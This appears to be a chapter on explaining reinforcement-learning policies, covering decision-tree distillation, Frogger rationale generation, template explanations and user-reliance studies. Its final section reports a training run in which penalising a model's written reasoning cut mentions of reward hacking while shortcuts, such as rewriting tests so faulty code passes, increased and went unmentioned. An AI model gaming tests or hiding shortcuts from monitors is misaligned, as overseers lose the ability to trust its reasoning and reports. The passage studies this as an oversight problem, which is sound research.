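*ReShap* takes the idea of a readable policy further by asking people to follow the policy themselves. The method fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to the recorded choices of a trained neural network. In the study, 50 people received a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and a list of numbers describing a state, and had to work out which action the tree gives for that state. They answered four questions and then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

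One question gave the values 6,892.5 for feature 12, 765.0 for feature 4 and 6,187.5 for feature 2. A tree from an earlier version of the work, Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, gives the answer in three steps:

1. Feature 12 is below 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is below 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is below 6,694.6, so go left, which leads to action 7.

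Anyone who can compare two numbers can do this. But the features are 16 numbers that a network produces by compressing the screen, and none has a known meaning. A person could answer all four questions correctly without learning whether the agent was avoiding a ghost or chasing a pill.

The questions also appear to be based on the earlier tree. The new Ms. Pac-Man tree starts by checking whether feature 13 is above 0.81, but the questions give no value for that feature, so nobody could have used the new tree to answer them. The study is therefore poor evidence about the policies the new method produces.

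*ReShap* concludes that its policies preserve "human comprehensibility and trust". It charts people's answers, response times and trust ratings but gives no overall accuracy figure or statistical test, and it tested no other format for comparison. Its trust task compares the tree with the original policy, but the rating it defines for that task covers only the tree, and the paper draws no conclusion about which one people trusted more. Qian and Zhao's earlier study used the same four-question design with 30 participants, all of whom had trained in reinforcement learning.

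The same method produced a much more informative tree for a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently. The features in this tree are physical quantities, such as vertical speed and rate of rotation. One branch amounts to firing the main engine if the craft is descending and not rotating too fast in one direction. The steps are as easy to follow as those for Ms. Pac-Man, but here a reader can also judge whether they make sense.

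### Does a readable policy need explaining?

*SPOT* (2025) argues for readable policies. Explanations added to a neural network afterwards can be incomplete or misleading, whereas a person can follow a small decision tree by hand and understand each of its rules. If the tree controls the agent, the explanation also matches the policy exactly, because both are the same tree.

The argument depends on the tree staying small. A tree d questions deep can have up to 2ᵈ endings, which is 8 at a depth of three and 1,024 at a depth of ten. The larger tree can still work as a local explanation, because explaining a single decision takes only ten questions, but it doesn't work as a global explanation, because nobody can keep a thousand branches in mind.

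Developers can prune a tree by removing branches that make little difference. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reduced a policy for balancing a pole on a cart from eight endings to six without loss of performance, but found that pruning too much lowers performance. The paper uses the number of endings as a stand-in for readability and says that user studies are still necessary. *ReShap* shows readers trees cut to a depth of three, but it measured performance and agreement with the original on the full trees.

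When a tree only imitates a neural network, it must also match the network closely. This is usually measured by the share of states in which both choose the same action. For one spacecraft agent, the tree agreed with the network in 78 per cent of states but earned 46 per cent of the network's reward. Another simple model, which calculates a weighted score for each action, agreed in 73 per cent of states and earned 198 per cent of the network's reward. A high share of matching actions does not guarantee a high reward, because a few wrong moves near the ground can affect the reward more than hundreds of correct ones higher up.

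*ReShap* responds by treating reward as the main measure and agreement as secondary. This makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network with the simpler model. But a model that earns twice the network's reward clearly behaves differently, so its rules could hide the network's faults from someone trying to understand the network.

The results for computer science experience suggest that readers also need some training. Even a reader who follows every step of a tree learns only which rule the agent applied. For example, the tree fitted to another Ms. Pac-Man agent contained no questions, only the instruction to take action 8. It matched all 173,506 recorded decisions and made the agent easy to predict, but it didn't show why the agent had learned to play that way. That explanation would have to come from the agent's training.

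## Explanations written by language models

Anyone can read an explanation in ordinary sentences, but it is hard to tell whether it describes the policy. A decision tree can match a policy exactly, but readers may still learn very little from it if its features have no names.

### Spoken reasons for a frog's moves

In the arcade game Frogger, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river of floating logs. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to give reasons for the frog's moves in the words a human player might use.

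Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which gave the team 225 moves and the players' reasons for them. The team used these reasons to write a grammar, which is a set of rules for producing similar sentences, and trained the network on the sentences the grammar produced. The grammar also specified which kind of sentence suited each situation, so the team could check the network's sentences. On three maps, the network produced a suitable sentence 69 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for a program that always gave the most common kind of sentence.

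The team then asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch food. Three robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves, one only announced them ("I will move right") and one displayed the numerical values of its actions. People were most satisfied with the reasons and least with the numbers, and all the differences were significant. One participant said the robot that gave reasons "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

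In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a network directly on players' explanations of their moves. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud, and a speech recognition program transcribed the explanation for the player to correct. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves. The network, of a type then common in machine translation, learned to produce a sentence from a list of symbols describing the objects on the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.

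One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog and wrote short reasons, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." The other received the whole board and wrote longer reasons. For example, it explained a move to the right as a way to be more central and have more time to react to cars from either side.

In the first study, 128 people watched five moves, each with three reasons: one from the network, the best human reason for that move, and a human reason picked at random. On a five-point scale, people rated whether each reason gave them confidence, seemed human, justified the move and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The network's reasons scored well above the random ones on all four questions and below the best human ones. Many of the random reasons described objects that weren't there, so they were easy to outscore.

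Another 65 people compared the two versions of the network. The longer reasons gave more people confidence in the agent, by 48 to 15. People also preferred them for a robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

### One explanation for two different policies

Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences *rationales*. The network that writes them receives the state s and the action a, but no information about how the policy chose the action:

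rationale = f(s, a)

If two policies make the same move in the same state, the network gives them the same rationale. One frog might move right because a truck is coming, and another because it always moves right on its third turn. The network has learned what people say when they move right near a truck, so it mentions the truck in both cases.

The first study is an extreme example, because the frog's moves came from human players. The network generated explanations for those moves without any record of the players' thoughts, and the study had no learned policy to understand. People could still judge that a rationale helped them understand the agent, because it fitted the scene and gave a reason they might have had themselves. One participant described the test as "Are these the same reasons I would [give] for this action?"

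The preference for longer rationales could cause practical problems. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a Q-learning agent plays Frogger well when it sees only a limited area around the frog. If the network that sees the whole board explained this agent's moves, its explanation could mention a log that the agent had no information about. Yet people wanted this network's explanations from a robot that had made a mistake, and one participant expected to use them to find and fix the fault in the robot's reasoning. That repair might not work, because the explanations would come from a network trained on other people's speech.

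The first paper acknowledges that rationales need not reflect how the system decides, and defends them by comparison with people. People often don't know what caused their own behaviour and make up a plausible reason when asked, and listeners accept it as some insight into the speaker's mind. But listeners share most of a speaker's needs and habits, so even a made-up reason is often close to the truth. They share far less with a policy that learned from a score, so a made-up reason for its behaviour is less likely to be accurate.

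A second defence is that rationales are quick and easy to understand, and that other methods can supplement them when accuracy matters. This defence is reasonable for someone who mainly needs to know about the situation. Unlike an empty explanation, a good rationale contains facts, for example that a truck is approaching. In Miller's terms, it is a justification rather than an explanation.

### Giving the language model facts about the policy

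A language model can write rationales without recordings of players because it has learned from large amounts of text how people explain their actions. If it receives only the state and the action, it has the same limitation as the Frogger network. Developers therefore also give it facts about the policy, such as records of past decisions, scores for the features that influenced a decision, or rules extracted from the policy. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, NavChat, which uses a language model to explain a navigation agent's decisions and a separate method to find the features that mattered most.

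This creates two opportunities for error. The facts may misrepresent the policy, and the language model may misreport the facts. Terra and colleagues ran into the second problem when they asked three language models to put their summaries of a policy into words. The models left out part of the information and described some of it badly. The team therefore uses a language model only to interpret the user's question, and a fixed template writes the answer:

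1. A user asks, for example, "When will you uptilt?" The language model turns the question into a database query.
2. The database returns every recorded state in which the agent took that action.
3. A program converts the numbers in each state into levels, such as low, medium and high. It places the boundaries between levels where the agent's choice of action tends to change.
4. The program groups similar states, drops the rare ones and keeps the features that have the same level throughout a group.
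5. The template turns each group into a condition and joins the conditions with "or".

The question about tilting came from a test with agents that adjust the antennas of mobile phone masts. The first condition in the answer covers five features, including interference, signal strength and the current tilt. With six levels per feature, the explanations of this policy contained about 20 conditions in total. Terra and colleagues did not test whether anyone could follow them.

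### Letting the explanation control the agent

Someone who reads "I do this when the signal is weak" will expect the agent to do it whenever the signal is weak. Terra and colleagues turn that expectation into rules that a program can test. Since an agent may take different actions under the same condition c, each rule has a weight:

w(c, a) = (times the agent took action a under c) / (times c occurred)

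If the agent tilted the antenna up 60 of the 100 times the signal was weak, the rule for tilting up has a weight of 0.6. The program picks the action with the highest total weight. If no condition fits the current state, it uses the closest one.

The first test runs the rules on recorded states and counts how often they pick the action the agent took. The second puts the rules in control and measures the reward they earn.

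| Task | Agent's actions matched | With the rules in control |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | 94% | Succeeded on some attempts |
| Tilting antennas, two levels | 70% | Reward of 5.44 (agent: 5.54) |
| Tilting antennas, six levels | 80% | Reward of 5.05 (agent: 5.54) |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 73% | 17% of the best score |
| Landing a spacecraft | 41% | Lost points overall |

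The figures for the pole and the spacecraft are averages over several versions with two levels. The highest possible antenna reward is 10.

As with the simplified models of the spacecraft agent, a closer match to the agent's actions did not guarantee more reward. The six-level antenna rules matched more of the agent's actions than the two-level rules but earned less reward.

The pole soon fell, although the rules matched almost three-quarters of the agent's actions. The method may lead to mistakes at critical moments because it drops rare states from its summaries, and a good agent rarely lets the pole get close to falling. An older method, Autonomous Policy Explanation, kept every state but produced no explanation for the pole or the car.

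Passing both tests would not prove that a condition caused an action, since a rule can fit every recorded choice and still be wrong about the cause. The tests also depend on the template, which makes it easy to turn each sentence back into an exact condition. If a language model had written the text freely, someone would first have to translate it into rules, which could add or remove errors.

### Fluent explanations and wrong answers

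Testing an explanation against the agent doesn't measure how it affects the reader. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied that effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, using puzzles and exam questions instead of an agent's actions. The AI was sometimes wrong, and participants earned money for each correct answer, so they had a reason to notice its mistakes.

The first experiment used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Each of 27 students answered three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heatmap of the image.

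| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, and the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate.

In a second experiment, 100 students, in five groups of 20, attempted ten puzzles each. Four of the groups had help from an AI, which was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. Cohen and colleagues counted a *recovery* when the AI was wrong and the student rejected its answer and found the right one. Students who read a language model's explanation recovered in 13 of 80 cases (16.2 per cent). Students who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer recovered in 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent).

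The paper's conclusion about this gap has changed. In the abstract of an earlier version, the team described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant without consistently making them more accurate. The team concluded that explanations of the visual puzzles "substantially suppress" recovery, and that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery. In the latest version, neither recovery (p = .055) nor accuracy (53.5 to 60.5 per cent) differed significantly across the four groups with AI help. The team now concludes that the best kind of help depends on the task.

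The newer conclusion is safer. The gap of 21 percentage points is between the highest and lowest of four groups, and picking out the extremes tends to exaggerate a difference. The two groups also received help from different AI systems. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, and the probabilities came from a network built for such puzzles, so one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Still, a gap that large would matter if it were real, and a p-value of .055 does not rule it out.

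The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 80 students and the same mix of right and wrong AI answers. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations, and human experts had written another set.

| Help | Students correct | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
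| With its explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Here the language model's explanations helped students both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and students who read them were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a question that is also a written argument because readers can check one against the other, whereas they have to turn a description of shapes back into a picture first. The probabilities were also less useful than before, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which of these reasons was responsible.

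The earlier abstract also called ratings such as trust and clarity poor predictors of performance. The averages in the latest version make these ratings look like better predictors. Students gave the highest ratings to the probabilities for the puzzles and to the language model's explanations for the logic questions, and in each case the group that received them was also the most accurate.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment that supports the earlier concern about reliance. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. An inconsistency makes an explanation worse, but it gives readers a reason for doubt that a smoother text would have hidden.

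### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers often train language models on human preferences by showing people two texts, asking which they like better, and rewarding the model for producing more of that kind. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reward a model for explanations that lead people to correct decisions. In their main task, people judge whether a human or an AI wrote a short social media post. The model gives them a list of hints that begin with "Look for", without a verdict.

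If x is the post, y the correct answer and e the explanation, training should maximise the average of

P(a person chooses y | x, e)

Asking people about every explanation during training would take far too long, so the team built a substitute:

1. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read posts with hints from ordinary language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3 per cent of the time.
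2. They trained a *simulator*, a set of small neural networks, to predict from a post and its hints how likely a person is to answer "AI".
3. A language model wrote eight sets of hints for each new post. The simulator estimated how likely each set was to lead a person to the right answer, and training made the model more likely to write the better ones.

The reward for an explanation was

log S(y | x, e) − 0.04 × drift − 0.001 × length

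S is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a person decides correctly. The drift term penalises the model for moving too far from its original writing style, and the last term penalises long explanations. The logarithm makes the penalty especially large for badly misleading hints. A fall in S from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers log S by 0.12, while a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69.

The team then tested the result on 1,277 new volunteers. The table gives the share of correct decisions with four kinds of trained explanation.

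| What the training rewarded | Posts by AI | Posts by people | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by people | 60.7% | 66.6% | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions by an AI imitating people | 48.2% | 61.8% | 55.1% |
| Correct answers by the model itself | 48.1% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| People's preferences | 45.0% | 63.0% | 54.3% |

Shu and colleagues estimate accuracy at 63.8 per cent with the new method, 55.2 per cent with the next best and 50.2 per cent with no explanation, after adjusting for differences between participants and posts. In a second task, people had to identify the party of a speaker in the US Congress. Their estimated accuracy was 61.7 per cent with the new method, 51.2 per cent with explanations from an untrained model given examples of helpful ones, and 50.7 per cent with no explanation.

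People did like the explanations produced by training on preferences, choosing them over ordinary ones 62.2 per cent of the time in a separate comparison. The 18,891 choices used for that training show why these explanations helped so little. When an AI had written the post and one explanation pointed towards an AI author while the other pointed towards a human, people preferred the first 50.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They favoured longer explanations more consistently, choosing the longer one 58.7 per cent of the time when it had over 50 extra words.

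The third row of the table shows that a model can know an answer without explaining it well. After training, the model in that row could identify the correct author 85.6 per cent of the time, but people who read its hints did only slightly better than chance.

A weakness of the new method is that it rewards correct decisions however people reach them. When an AI had written the post, the new hints pointed towards an AI author 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with less than 40 per cent for every other method. Readers may have learned what to look for or just followed the slant of the hints. If they followed the slant, telling them a good model's verdict might have helped them more, but no group in the experiment received one. A test on new posts without hints, like the one that followed the chess lessons, would show whether readers had learned anything.

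The simulator also predicted that people would be right 71.2 per cent of the time with the explanations trained to score well on it, which was 7.5 percentage points too high. It did not overestimate accuracy for any of the other three methods. Training had evidently produced some hints that worked better on the simulator than on people.

Shu and colleagues' objective could be adapted to explain an agent, although they did not try this. A clip of Ms. Pac-Man could replace the post, and users could decide which goal the agent was pursuing. Explanations would then earn reward for users' accuracy instead of their satisfaction. However, the objective does not reward faithfulness, so a false account of the agent would earn full reward if it led people to name the right goal.

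### Agents that write out their reasoning

Many current agents are language models, and they often write out their reasoning before they act. If such a model controlled the parcel robot, it might write that the fire door is sometimes locked and then choose the long corridor. This written reasoning seems to make a separate explanation unnecessary.

This text has a better claim to be an explanation than a Frogger rationale, because it comes before the action and can influence it. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the action depends on both the situation s and the written reasoning:

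P(action | s, reasoning)

But the formula still includes s, so the model can respond to the situation directly, through calculations that never appear as words. The Motional and MIT car, by contrast, scores its possible paths using only the concepts behind its display. The language model's written reasoning could be what decided the action, an incomplete account of what did, or text that made no difference. One way to find out is to edit the reasoning, for example by replacing the locked door with an open one, and see whether the robot changes its route.

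Training can also change what a model writes without a matching change in what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case involving *reward hacking*, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a shortcut its designers did not intend. For instance, a programming agent might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes.

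In a small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while hacking-related features of its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

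Together, these percentages imply a larger change than either does alone. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen fewer mentions of hacking and probably concluded that training was going well.

Google compared this with a similar run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The evidence is limited because the run was small, was not part of any released model and had not been planned as an experiment. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalise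 what its models write in their reasoning.

The written reasoning was still of some use at the end of the run, when the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. If a model writes that it is about to rewrite a test, there is good reason to check the test. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the work is honest, especially if training has rewarded or penalised what the model writes in its reasoning. The same applies to ordinary explanations. The fire door may have affected the parcel robot's choice even if the robot's reasoning never mentions it.

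Two other observations suggest that this kind of explanation could become less reliable. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control its written reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. A model with more control over the text can more easily leave things out. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. If they are right, even an accurate text would cover less of how the model chooses its actions.
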